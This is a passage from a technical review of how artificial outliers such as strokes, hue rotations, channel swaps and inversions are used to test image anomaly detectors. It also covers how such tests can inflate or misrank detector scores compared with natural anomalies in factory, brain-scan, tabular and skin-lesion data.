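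Both corrections can push a channel outside the range from 0 to 255. For example, a bright yellow pixel, (250, 250, 50), has a luma of 227.2. Rotating its hue by 180° gives the blue (50, 50, 250), with a luma of 72.8. Adding the missing 154.4 to each channel gives (204.4, 204.4, 404.4), where blue exceeds the limit. If the program clips blue to 255, luma falls to 210.2, so some of the brightness difference returns. Clipping also makes the blue much paler.

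The program can mix the impossible colour with a grey of the same luma instead of clipping it, using just enough grey to bring every channel into range. Both colours have a luma of 227.2, so any mixture of them does too. Here the result is about (224, 224, 255), a nearly white blue that keeps the brightness but loses most of the saturation. Ordinary screens can't show a vivid blue as bright as that yellow, since pure blue, (0, 0, 255), has a luma of only 29. Smaller rotations and darker source images reduce the problem.

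A tester can also edit the image in LAB, a colour system that stores lightness in one channel, L, and colour in two others, A and B. Jézéquel and colleagues used this separation to train a network that predicts an image's missing colours from its lightness and the colours near its border. To make an outlier, the tester can rotate A and B while leaving L unchanged. Some of the resulting colours will again fall outside the RGB range, so the program has to check luma after converting back.

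Holding luma constant hides the edit only from a detector that uses the same greyscale conversion. Some programs average the three channels instead. The plain rotation from (200, 50, 50) to (50, 200, 50) leaves that average at 100, but the luma-corrected pixel (6.8, 156.8, 6.8) has an average of about 57. To check for leakage, the tester can convert the source images and the outliers to greyscale as the detector does, and score them again. If the AUROC remains well above 0.5, the detector can still detect the edit from brightness.

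### Swapping, inverting and recolouring

Channel permutation puts the red, green and blue values in one of six possible orders, including the original. Two of the other five rotate the hue by exactly 120° or 240°. The remaining three swap two channels, which reflects the colour wheel. Swapping green and blue, for example, exchanges greens and blues but leaves pure reds unchanged. If a program picks among all six orders at random, one image in six stays the same, and the highest expected AUROC falls to about 0.92, by the formula given for invisible strokes.

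Channel inversion replaces each value x in a colour channel with 255 − x. Inverting all three channels gives a photographic negative. Inverting one or two adds colour to most greys.

The table shows what these edits do to a red pixel and a grey one. It also includes two recipes from Rashtchian and colleagues. One converts the image to greyscale. The other converts it to HSL, then treats the three HSL numbers as red, green and blue values. The table's values for this second recipe are based on the assumption that all three numbers run from 0 to 255.

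| Edit | Red pixel (200, 50, 50), luma 95 | Grey pixel (100, 100, 100), luma 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate hue by 120° | (50, 200, 50), luma 138 | No change |
| Swap red and green | (50, 200, 50), luma 138 | No change |
| Swap green and blue | No change | No change |
| Invert all channels | (55, 205, 205), luma 160 | (155, 155, 155), luma 155 |
| Invert red only | (55, 50, 50), luma 51 | (155, 100, 100), luma 116 |
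| Convert to greyscale | (95, 95, 95), luma 95 | No change |
| Read HSL as RGB | (0, 153, 125), luma 104 | (0, 0, 100), luma 11 |

Full inversion is a poor test of colour sensitivity because it also reverses light and dark. Greyscale conversion is the only edit here that removes colour and keeps luma, apart from rounding. It tests whether a detector responds to missing colour, but not whether it responds to a wrong colour.

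Permutation and inversion both appear in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which introduced training detectors with a large, varied collection of unrelated images as example outliers. The weight these images get during training is adjustable. To choose it without using the test outliers, the researchers made a separate set of outliers by corrupting normal images. "RGB Ghosted" images have shifted and reordered colour channels, and "Inverted" images have some or all of their channels inverted. The paper does not define "shifted". Judging by the name, the channels probably move sideways relative to one another, which would leave ghost-like coloured fringes along the edges of objects. The edit would then also change shapes slightly, and a detector could respond to the fringes instead of the colours.

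*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019) reused these recipes to tune its method, but swapped the two names in its descriptions. It defines "Inverted Images" as having shifted and reordered channels, and "RGB Ghosted" images as having inverted channels. The mistake may be only in the text, and it doesn't affect the paper's results on test outliers, which came from other sources. But anyone who rebuilt the images from both papers' descriptions would get two different sets called "Inverted", one of which might leave grey areas unchanged while the other reversed light and dark. Publishing the formula with the name would reduce this risk.

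All these edits apply the same change to the whole image, so the result resembles a camera or cable fault more than a fault in an object. To imitate a discoloured object, the tester has to recolour the object alone. Neither of the two outlier-exposure papers includes a method for this. One approach is to draw or compute an outline of the object, rotate the hue inside it, and blend the result into the original along the edge, as for a smooth-edged stroke.

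Recolouring a single object leaves traces that a detector might react to. Pixels on the boundary contain a mixture of object and background, so a red ball turned green may keep a thin red rim. Red light reflected from the ball onto a white table will also stay red. Editing the whole image instead recolours the background too. Rotating the hues in a photograph of a red car by 120° turns the car green, which is a normal colour for a car, but turns the blue sky pink. The detector may then give the image a high score because of the sky rather than the car.

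*Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) gives a more realistic recipe for a change of lighting, originally made for training networks. It picks a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, computes the colour of light that an ideal glowing body gives off at that temperature, and multiplies the image's red, green and blue values by the amounts of red, green and blue in that light. It then adjusts brightness and contrast. Low temperatures give orange light and high ones give bluish light. Unlike hue rotation, this edit tints greys, just as a white wall looks orange under a warm lamp. Because the edit can imitate a change of lamp, the edited images may belong among the inliers.

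### When a detector should notice colour

A colour-change test measures how sensitive a detector is to colour. That sensitivity is useful only if the wrong colour means something is wrong.

Whether a colour change counts as an anomaly depends on the application. In a factory that makes pink tablets, a brown tablet may be spoiled even though its shape is normal, and a detector that ignores colour would miss it. For a camera that looks for unusual objects on a road, a car repainted from red to green is still an ordinary car, and flagging it is a false alarm. A score near chance on recoloured cars would therefore be a good result for that detector. In a paint shop where every car in a batch should be the same red, the green car would be an anomaly.

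Zini and colleagues similarly regard colour as irrelevant for recognising vehicles but critical for birds and vegetables. The normal class can also contain several colours. Jézéquel and colleagues give the example of horses, which may have coats of different colours. Recolouring a brown horse black produces an inlier, but recolouring it green does not, so the same type of edit can need different labels depending on the angle and the source image.

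Hue rotation may also fail to produce the anomaly that matters. A white tablet often goes bad by turning slightly yellow, but white has no hue, so hue rotation leaves it unchanged. To imitate yellowing, the program has to add colour, for example by lowering the blue channel from 240 to 200 in a pixel of (240, 240, 240). Rotation visibly changes pink tablets, but turning pink into bright green is a much larger change than most real discolouration. A detector that scores well on green tablets may still miss faintly brown ones. If the factory has photographs of spoiled tablets, the tester can measure their colours and reproduce them.

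### How training can teach a detector to ignore colour

Many detectors start with features from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, often without labels. One popular way to train such a network is to make two altered copies of each photograph and reward the network for giving both similar features. The alterations usually include colour jitter, which randomly changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and sometimes a conversion to greyscale. If one copy of an apple is red and the other is blue, the network can match them only by relying on something other than colour, so it gradually learns to ignore the kind of change that a colour-change test applies.

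Zini and colleagues measured the effect by training networks with different image alterations and then fitting a simple classifier to their features. On 32-by-32-pixel pictures of 102 kinds of flower, the standard colour jitter gave 30.00% accuracy. Leaving out the greyscale step raised this to 36.96%, and replacing the standard jitter with their lighting-based alteration raised it to 42.75%. They also found that the network trained with standard jitter had far fewer neurons that respond differently to colour and greyscale versions of an image.

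Colour jitter remains popular because it often helps. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 general classes, standard jitter gave 59.93% accuracy, against 47.31% with the lighting-based version and 41.93% with no colour alteration. Its disadvantage on flowers also disappeared with larger pictures. At 224 by 224 pixels, with networks trained on a bigger set of photographs, standard jitter reached 93.16% and the lighting-based version 90.29%. Zini and colleagues suspect that larger pictures show enough shape and texture to identify a flower without relying much on colour. If so, the higher accuracy offers little reassurance about detecting colour changes, since a hue-rotated flower has the same shape and nearly the same texture as the original.

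These experiments classified flowers rather than scoring anomalies. Rashtchian and colleagues ran a closer test, in which they trained small networks to recognise altered images. One network used features from SimCLR, a training method of the kind just described. It labelled 45% of images with a 64° hue rotation as unaltered, even though it had been trained on that exact rotation. An anomaly detector, which normally gets no such training, could miss more.

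Training a network with random alterations doesn't always make it insensitive to them. SimCLR's training also included blurring, yet blurred images could still be detected from its features about as well as from those of other methods. When Rashtchian and colleagues used SimCLR's final layer instead of the one before it, accuracy across all 31 labels (30 alterations and "unaltered") fell from 90.67% to 75.79% with small networks of the same width. Much of the insensitivity therefore arises in the final layer, and a developer may be able to avoid that part by taking features from the previous layer.

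A detector may not use colour information even when its features contain it. In another experiment, Rashtchian and colleagues trained small networks to recognise a family of recolouring edits that included inversion, then tested them on greyscale conversion and hue shifts, which belonged to the same family but were not used in training. With features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the small network assigned 52% of the new edits to the right family. With features from MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, the figure was 22%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten families. Yet MAE's features had been more sensitive than SimCLR's to changes of hue when the small network was trained on those changes. A detector's score on inverted images is therefore weak evidence of how it would score on hue-rotated ones.

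Training can also make a detector more sensitive to colour. Jézéquel and colleagues rotated the hue of normal images by one of several evenly spaced angles and trained their network to identify the angle. To do this, the network has to learn what colours normal objects have. If every training image shows a yellow lemon, a green lemon must have had its hue rotated. When a new image arrives, the detector rotates its hue by known angles and measures how well the network identifies them. An object with unfamiliar colours tends to cause mistakes, which raise its anomaly score.

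Training a detector on hue rotations would give it an advantage in a test made by hue rotation, just as training on strokes would in a test made with strokes. If the training used four evenly spaced angles starting at 0°, for instance, it would already include rotations by 90°, 180° and 270°. Before choosing the edit, the tester should find out which colour changes the detector's training included and whether the developer trained it to ignore or recognise them.

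## How artificial outliers can flatter a detector

The favourable bias of a test is a detector's AUROC on the test set minus its AUROC on the natural anomalies of interest. If a detector scores 0.95 on strokes and 0.80 on real scratches, the bias is 0.15. A negative value means the test makes the detector look worse than it is. The bias depends on the application as well as the test, because two factories with different faults can use the same strokes. It is hard to measure when natural anomalies are scarce, which is also when testers most need strokes. They then have to judge from how the test was built whether it is likely to overstate the detector's performance.

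### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

An inflated score misleads anyone who wants to know how many faults a detector will miss, but not necessarily someone choosing between detectors. If a test adds 0.10 to every detector's AUROC, the best detector still comes first. But suppose detector A leads detector B on the test. If A's score is inflated more than B's, and the difference is larger than A's lead, the test ranks them wrongly, because B is better at detecting natural anomalies.

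Real anomalies usually come in several types, and AUROC combines them in a simple way. For a fixed set of inliers,

AUROC on a mixture = w₁ × AUROC₁ + w₂ × AUROC₂ + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each type and add up to 1. This follows from the definition of AUROC, because picking a random outlier from a mixture is the same as picking a type with probability equal to its share, then picking a random outlier of that type. FPR95 averages in the same way, because its threshold depends only on the inliers.

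An invented factory has two kinds of anomaly, bold marks and subtle faults. Detector A is excellent on bold marks and poor on subtle faults, while detector B is good on both. The tester uses only strokes, which imitate the bold marks perfectly, but 90% of the factory's real anomalies are subtle.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on bold marks (and on the strokes) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
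| AUROC on subtle faults | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| AUROC on the factory's anomalies | 0.639 | 0.855 |
| Favourable bias of the stroke test | 0.351 | 0.045 |

For A, the third row is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.639. A wins the stroke test by 0.09 but loses in the factory by 0.216. All of the bias in this example comes from leaving out the subtle faults, not from a flaw in any individual stroke.

A leads by 0.09 on bold marks and B leads by 0.25 on subtle faults, so they tie when subtle faults make up 0.09/(0.09 + 0.25), or about 26%, of the anomalies. A tester who doesn't know the exact share can still choose B with confidence if the share is clearly above 26%.

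### Cues that are too strong

Bold marks are often easy to detect because they change simple properties of an image, such as its brightness, by a large amount. The effect is especially clear in detectors that score an image by how badly they rebuild it. Ruff and colleagues give the usual score as

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the rebuilt image. This is the same squared error, summed over all pixels, as in the earlier comparison of strokes on a digit.

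Suppose a detector of this kind cannot reproduce a defect and instead rebuilds the clean image underneath. Its error on clean images has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. A 3-by-20-pixel stroke changes 60 pixels. If each changes by 1, the full range from black to white, the stroke adds 60 × 1² = 60 to the error. That is 30 standard deviations, so the detector perfectly separates images with strokes from clean ones.

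If the same 60 pixels change by only 0.1, the stroke adds 60 × 0.1² = 0.6 to the score, or 0.3 standard deviations. If inlier and outlier scores both follow normal distributions with equal spread, the difference between a random outlier's score and a random inlier's score has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.83. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is about 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

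The detector rebuilds the clean image equally well in both cases. The faint mark goes unnoticed because its contribution is small next to the detector's ordinary errors. (The calculation treats the stroke's contribution as a simple addition, which is right on average if the ordinary errors are unrelated to the stroke.)

Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, found the same pattern in brain scans. They took scans of healthy people, with pixel intensities from 0 to 1, and replaced a disc inside each brain with a single shade of grey. They then simulated a detector that removed the disc completely but blurred the rest of the picture. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the truly anomalous pixels get the highest scores. It was high for very bright discs but fell sharply for discs with intensities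 between about 0.2 and 0.6, even when the blurring was slight. Brain pixels had an average intensity of about 0.45, so the detector had trouble with discs about as bright as normal tissue.

Texture made almost no difference. Meissen and colleagues shuffled the pixels inside the disc at random, which destroyed the brain's structure there but kept the overall brightness. The results were close to those for a plain disc of average brightness, although a person would spot the scrambled patch at once.

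The experiments also included real trained networks, which did not always remove the disc. The network that rebuilt healthy scans most faithfully tended to rebuild the discs as well, and its average precision fell steeply as the discs became less bright. A test with very bright marks would have hidden this weakness too. The experiments are direct evidence that the tester's choice of shade can greatly change the same detector's results. However, all the discs were artificial, so the experiments don't measure how much any of these results differed from performance on real disease.

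Natural anomalies can also have strong cues, such as brightness. In *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021) used FLAIR scans, a type of brain scan in which many lesions look bright. They found that simply marking the brightest pixels located lesions better than several machine-learning methods. If a hospital only needs to find these bright lesions, a test with bright artificial marks may not overstate a detector's performance. The test would overstate it if the hospital also needs to find lesions that are about as bright as healthy tissue.

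Colour changes can provide equally simple cues. A detector that computes only the average colour of each photograph would easily separate pink tablets from the same tablets turned green. But it would probably miss a brown spot covering 1% of the picture. The spot moves the average by only 1% of the difference between brown and pink, and ordinary variation in lighting changes the average by more than that.

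### Traces left by the editing program

An editing program can also change an image in ways the tester did not intend. Suppose the tester saves the altered images as JPEG files but keeps the inliers in a lossless format. JPEG compression changes most pixels slightly. If it changes each of the 784 pixels in a small digit image by 0.03, and the detector rebuilds the uncompressed version, the squared error rises by 784 × 0.03², or about 0.71, which is more than the faint stroke added. Compression alone would give an AUROC of about 0.60, the faint stroke alone 0.58, and the two together about 0.68.

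Colour edits are equally prone to this problem. A program that converts an image to OpenCV's 8-bit hue scale and back rounds each hue to a multiple of two degrees, even if it rotates the hue by zero. Resizing also leaves traces, but these may lower the score. Shrinking the source images for editing and then enlarging them blurs them slightly, and autoencoders often reconstruct blurred images with less error. The stroke test would then understate the detector's ability. A sham edit, which runs an inlier through the same program with the visible change set to zero, can reveal traces of either kind.

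The edge of an edit is a more visible trace, because pixel values often jump at the border of a pasted patch, whereas many real lesions fade into the surrounding tissue. Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2023), in *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge*, tried to stop their detector from relying on such jumps. The challenge organisers give teams only normal brain and abdominal scans, then test the detectors on a secret set that contains both natural and artificial anomalies.

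Naval Marimont and Tarroni trained their detector to mark artificial anomalies, which they made by blending a patch from one healthy scan into another. The detector could have succeeded by looking for sharp borders, without learning what normal anatomy looks like. To prevent this, they smoothed the patch's outline so that the pasted tissue faded in gradually from the edge to the centre.

They first checked whether the problem was real. A network trained on sharp-edged boxes reached an average precision of 0.845 on a test set of 50 healthy abdominal scans and 150 with sharp-edged artificial anomalies. When they added 60 anomalies with smooth edges to the test set, the same network's average precision fell to 0.740. They concluded that the network relied on sharp edges, but some of the fall may have occurred because smoothing also weakens the outer part of an anomaly, making it less severe.

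Adding smooth edges to the training anomalies lowered the average precision on the larger test set to 0.681, because the network got worse at finding sharp-edged anomalies even as it improved on the harder ones. More varied shapes helped, and combining a network trained on sharp edges with one trained on both sharp and smooth edges raised the average precision to 0.881. Their final entry came first overall in the 2022 challenge, but the challenge's results combine natural and artificial anomalies, so the win doesn't show how much smoothing helped with the natural ones.

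### Severity chosen by the tester

Even if an edit leaves no accidental traces, the tester still chooses its strength. In the squared-error example, the tester can get almost any AUROC from 0.5 to 1 through that choice alone. In the table, only the contrast varies, while the detector and the 60 changed pixels stay the same.

| Change per pixel | Added error | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
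| 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A tester can end up near the bottom of this table without meaning to favour the detector, because people check their edits by eye and an obvious edit looks like a sensible anomaly. If the real scratches change pixels by about 0.2, a test with strokes of 0.5 has a favourable bias of 0.20.

Severe edits can also hide real differences between detectors. Suppose a second detector has the same mean error on clean images but a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2. At a contrast of 0.2, its AUROC is about 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the first detector. At a contrast of 0.5 or more, both score 1.00, so the test can't distinguish them.

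Artificial outliers in tables of numbers raise the same problem. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) used test sets in which both the normal records and the outliers were artificial. One version modelled the normal records as a set of clusters, each with a bell-shaped spread, and drew outliers from the same clusters after multiplying the variance by a number α. Steinbuss and Böhm set α to 5, although the earlier work they built on had proposed 9. Since distance grows with the square root of variance, outliers lie about 2.2 times as far from the centre as normal records when α is 5, and 3 times as far when it is 9.

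Steinbuss and Böhm point out that a detector's score depends directly on α, so a tester can raise or lower it at will. They therefore don't consider the score alone very meaningful, and give more weight to how detectors rank on each kind of outlier. Ranking detectors is a good approach for stroke tests too, as long as the strokes are faint enough for the detectors' scores to differ.

### Too few kinds of anomaly

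The ranking of detectors can depend heavily on the kind of outlier. Steinbuss and Böhm compared several established detectors on test sets modelled on 19 real datasets, using three kinds of artificial outlier. Global outliers are scattered evenly over the whole range of the data, and local outliers lie just outside a cluster. Dependency outliers have ordinary values in every column but combine them in ways that normal records do not, such as a person who is 190 cm tall and weighs 40 kg.

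The Local Outlier Factor, one of the detectors, compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. When it used only five neighbours, it did worst overall on global outliers and best overall on the other two kinds. Isolation Forest, which looks for records that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, did well on real data but scored close to chance on dependency outliers. Someone who tested only global outliers would have rejected the detector that was best at finding the other two kinds. The global outliers, which were scattered evenly, were also easier to detect than real ones, as in their survey, so this test would also have made detectors look better than they are on real outliers.

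These results directly concern testing, and they show that the problem in the invented factory can occur with established detectors. However, they come from tabular data rather than images, and they don't show how often stroke tests reverse the ranking of image detectors.

Adding more recipes helps only if they differ in the features the detector responds to. A detector that responds to sharp dark lines may easily find zigzags, dotted lines and hatching, but still miss a dent, a stain with soft edges or a missing screw. Steinbuss and Böhm note that there are infinitely many possible types of outlier, even among dependency outliers alone, so no list of recipes can cover them all. The recipes also need sensible weights. If a test contains equal numbers of ten kinds of stroke, each kind counts for a tenth of the final AUROC, however rare or common the corresponding fault is in the factory.

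### Similar edits in training and testing

A detector trained on strokes or hue rotations has an advantage in a test that uses the same edits. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) measured the effect of such overlap in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*. They trained detectors on normal images and copies altered by one kind of edit, then tested them on outliers made by a known edit. In one comparison, where the test outliers were flipped images, a detector trained with flipped copies had an AUROC of 0.98, while one trained with CutOut, which blanks out part of the image, had an AUROC of 0.67.

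They also tested outliers that resemble strokes and colour changes. For CutOut outliers, they compared a denoising autoencoder, which learns to turn altered images back into the originals, with an ordinary autoencoder trained without edits. Of 13 training edits, only CutOut and two forms of cutting and pasting, all of which change one part of the image, brought a clear improvement. Most of the others, including the colour changes, made the detector worse. With colour-inverted outliers and a different detector, training on inversion or other colour changes helped most, while edits to one part of the image reduced accuracy.

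A high score can be accurate even when the training and test edits overlap. If a factory's real fault is that some parts are upside down, training on flipped images helps the detector find that fault, and a score of 0.98 may be a fair estimate. The score becomes biased when the test edit is meant to represent a wider range of anomalies, because a detector trained on flips may score well without being able to find the others.

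Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, studied how anomalies in the training data can make a detector better at catching some anomalies and worse at catching others. They define relative scoring bias as the difference in recall (the share of anomalies caught) between two detectors that falsely flag the same share of inliers. This differs from favourable bias as defined above, which compares one detector's results on two sets of anomalies.

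In one experiment, the normal images were small pictures of tops from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. Each detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of normal images. One detector, Deep SVDD, trained only on tops. A related detector, Deep SAD, also trained on 600 pictures of shirts labelled as anomalies. The table gives the share of each kind of clothing that the two detectors caught.

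| Test anomalies | Trained on tops only | Also trained on shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Coats | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Pullovers | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Boots | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Trousers | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Sneakers | 0.55 | 0.12 |

Training on shirts made the detector much better at catching similar clothes, such as coats, but also made it miss most of the boots it would otherwise have caught. Over the eight kinds of clothing that neither detector had seen in training, these gains and losses almost cancelled out, with a mean recall of 0.38 without the shirts and 0.40 with them. Training on shirts would have looked hugely beneficial in a test with only coats and hugely harmful in a test with only boots.

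The harm depended on which anomalies were used for training. When Ye and colleagues used sneakers instead of shirts, Deep SAD's recall on sandals rose from 0.30 to 0.99, while its recall on coats hardly changed. They suggest that training anomalies similar to normal images, as shirts are to tops, cause larger changes in how the detector scores everything else.

These experiments are about training, and their anomalies were real kinds of clothing, not edited pictures. The experiments show how stroke tests could be biased, but not that they are. If training on strokes makes a detector better at finding strokes but worse at finding subtle faults, a stroke test will measure only the improvement.

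Ye and colleagues also calculated how many labelled examples a tester needs to estimate the difference between two detectors. The number grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error requires about four times as many examples. But the calculation assumes that the test anomalies are an unbiased sample of the anomalies that will occur in use, and random strokes may not be such a sample.

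Overlap can also arise without any training on artificial anomalies. Steinbuss and Böhm warn that a program for generating test data can favour detectors built on the same model. One of their programs used a vine copula, a model of how the columns in a table depend on one another. A detector that also uses a vine copula would have an advantage on that data, because the data was generated to fit its assumptions. They didn't measure the advantage, but they suggest leaving such detectors out of the comparison. A similar problem could occur with images if a tester made outliers with the same type of network that one of the detectors uses to rebuild images.

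A detector can learn to find artificial defects without learning much about real ones. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of methods for industrial inspection, warns that training on artificial corruptions may teach a detector shortcuts that don't correspond to the defects that occur in use. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate normal photographs from copies with artificial defects. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.995 on real defects in MVTec AD's textures, such as carpet and leather, but only 0.70 on real defects in reusable plastic containers.

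Wahyudi and colleagues also measured the angle between the changes that artificial and real defects caused in the classifier's features. An angle of 0° would mean that both changed the features in the same direction, and 90° that the changes were unrelated. The angle was 42° for the textures and 73° for the containers. They tested only on real defects, so the AUROCs show how useful the artificial defects were for training. The angles also matter for testing, because a detector could easily find an artificial defect that changes mostly unrelated features and still miss the real one.

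### Tuning and selection

Even a detector that never trained on strokes can get an inflated score on them if its developer uses the test to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a detector, all with a true AUROC of 0.80 on the test's outliers. If each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the 20 will score about 0.84 on average, with the extra 0.04 due to chance.

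Making more outliers reduces this random error, but it doesn't remove the bias from using strokes to choose a version. If some versions are more sensitive to sharp dark lines, the developer will tend to choose them, whether or not they are better at finding real faults. Reporting the chosen version's score on a fresh set of strokes would correct for luck, but the developer would still have chosen it for its sensitivity to strokes.

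Yoo and colleagues criticise this kind of choice in published work on anomaly detection. Some researchers picked whichever training edit did best in their experiments. Others trained with different example outliers for different tests. For CIFAR-10 they used the much larger collection it came from, and for ImageNet they used a larger version of ImageNet. Someone who installs a detector to catch unknown anomalies can't choose its training data this way, so the published scores may be higher than the detector would achieve in use.

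The MOOD organisers limit tuning by keeping the test set secret and giving each team only overall results for its final entry. Teams can still tune their detectors on their own artificial outliers. Naval Marimont and Tarroni's detector did poorly on larger artificial anomalies, so they doubled the size of the patches used in training and changed how the detector scanned each image. On their own artificial test set, average precision rose from 0.881 to 0.940. They had tuned these settings only on abdominal scans, and they suggest this may explain why their entry came first on abdominal scans but fourth on brain scans in the part of the challenge that involved marking anomalous pixels.

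## Scores on artificial and natural anomalies compared

Direct evidence of favourable bias requires testing one trained detector, with the same settings, on artificial outliers and natural anomalies from the same application. There is little evidence of this kind. One striking pair of results compares strokes on handwritten digits with defects in factory products, so the images differ as well as the anomalies. A more careful study of ink and colour charts in skin photographs comes closer, because it recolours real charts and scores them again.

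### Strokes on digits and defects in products

In their 2020 review, Ruff and colleagues tested nine detectors on both MNIST-C and MVTec AD. Two of them, an autoencoder and deep one-class classification, ranked in opposite order on the two tests. Deep one-class classification trains a network to map normal images close to a single point and scores each image by its distance from that point. The last column averages each detector's scores over MVTec AD's 15 kinds of object and texture.

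| AUROC | Dotted lines on digits | Zigzags on digits | Defects in products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.631 |
| Deep one-class classification | 0.864 | 0.943 | 0.879 |

Anyone who chose between the two detectors by their scores on strokes would have picked the autoencoder, which did about 0.25 worse on the products.

Subtracting the last column from the others, which gives 0.369 for the autoencoder, does not measure bias alone, because the tests differ in several ways. A bright line on the black background of an MNIST-C digit produces a large reconstruction error, while the MVTec AD photographs show detailed surfaces that an autoencoder may reconstruct badly even when they have no defects. The same autoencoder might do just as badly on strokes drawn over carpet, which would mean that the first test was easy because of the digits rather than the strokes.

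The training and the features also differed between the two tests. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* that pretrained features change the ranking of methods, so they give all 36 algorithms in their benchmark the same features for each type of data. Ruff and colleagues' result is a good reason to distrust stroke tests, but it can't show how large the bias is. Measuring that would require drawing the strokes on photographs of undamaged bottles and screws.

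MVTec AD is an imperfect substitute for natural anomalies too. Its makers damaged the objects by hand to imitate production faults. The damage is physical, so the photographs contain no traces of editing software, but a person still chose what to damage and how badly. For example, the dataset includes eight metal nuts marked with black ink and eight marked with blue, a more even split than one would expect from accidents.

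### Where detectors stand now, and what artificial training points add

The autoencoder's 0.631 is outdated, as Wahyudi and colleagues' 0.995 on MVTec AD's textures shows. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly high results on 14 of the 15 kinds of product, using the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure much like average precision. One of its detectors scored from 0.900 on transistors to 1.000 on grids and leather, averaging 0.972.

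These figures aren't exactly comparable with an AUROC, because the area under the precision–recall curve depends on the share of anomalies in the test. Random guessing would score between 0.33 and 0.82 on these products. Lau and colleagues' detectors had also seen one real type of defect from each product during training. Even so, a detector that scores poorly on MVTec AD today is much worse than most others.

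Lau and colleagues also trained with artificial anomalies, but generated them numerically instead of drawing them. They used a pretrained network to turn each photograph into a list of 1,024 numbers, then made anomalies by sampling uniformly from the whole range of possible lists, so an anomaly need not correspond to any picture.

They use a medical example to show why such points can help. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on healthy patients and on sick patients with high blood pressure. A new patient with very low blood pressure does not resemble the sick ones, so the classifier may label this patient healthy. If the developer adds artificial patients spread over the full range of blood pressures, the classifier learns that low readings are abnormal too.

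Adding these points improved a basic classifier on 19 of the 24 categories of anomaly absent from its training data. On one category of network attack, its score rose from 0.345, which was worse than guessing, to 0.793. But on the same attacks, another detector's score fell from 0.930 to 0.856.

These are all scores on real anomalies after training with artificial ones, so they don't show how well uniform points would work as test outliers. Uniform points would probably be too easy to detect, like the evenly spread outliers that Steinbuss and Böhm tested. Strokes are edits of real images, so results for uniform points are weak evidence of how well strokes would work.

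### Red ink is easier to find than black

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied marks that occur in ordinary medical photographs. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which many people who were counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments showed that people notice an unexpected object more easily if it resembles what they are watching, and Anthony and colleagues report a similar effect in detectors.

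They trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, using 25,266 images without rulers, ink or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors could separate 6,316 clean images from photographs with pen marks or colour charts on or around the lesion. These marks and charts were already in the original photographs, so they count as natural anomalies.

It is useful for a detector to flag out-of-distribution images because the classifier is less accurate on them. Anthony and colleagues report in their slides that its accuracy was 90.8% on ordinary images and 74.3% on out-of-distribution ones. In the ink test, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points for purple ink and 9 for black.

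The study covers 40 detectors. Seventeen are feature-based and compare an image's features inside the classifier with those of the training images. Thirteen are confidence-based and rely mainly on the classifier's output, on the theory that an unfamiliar image should lower the classifier's confidence. Five need the classifier to be trained in a special way, and five work without a classifier.

Anthony and colleagues sorted the marks by how close their colour was to the average colour of a lesion, a reddish brown with RGB values (176, 116, 77). The distance between two colours is the square root of the summed squared differences in red, green and blue. The black charts average (66, 61, 60), so their distance is

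√(110² + 55² + 17²) ≈ 124.

Red, orange and yellow charts lie within 90 of the lesion colour and count as similar, while the other charts count as dissimilar. Red ink counts as similar, and green, purple and black ink count as dissimilar.

The table shows AUROCs for two feature-based detectors, Mahalanobis and KNN, and two confidence-based ones, DICE and GradNorm. KNN measures how far an image's features are from those of the closest training images.

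| Detector | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| KNN | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DICE | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| GradNorm | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

On real pen marks, Mahalanobis beats DICE by 0.08 for those in red ink and loses to it by 0.07 for those in the other inks, so ink colour is enough to reverse the ranking.

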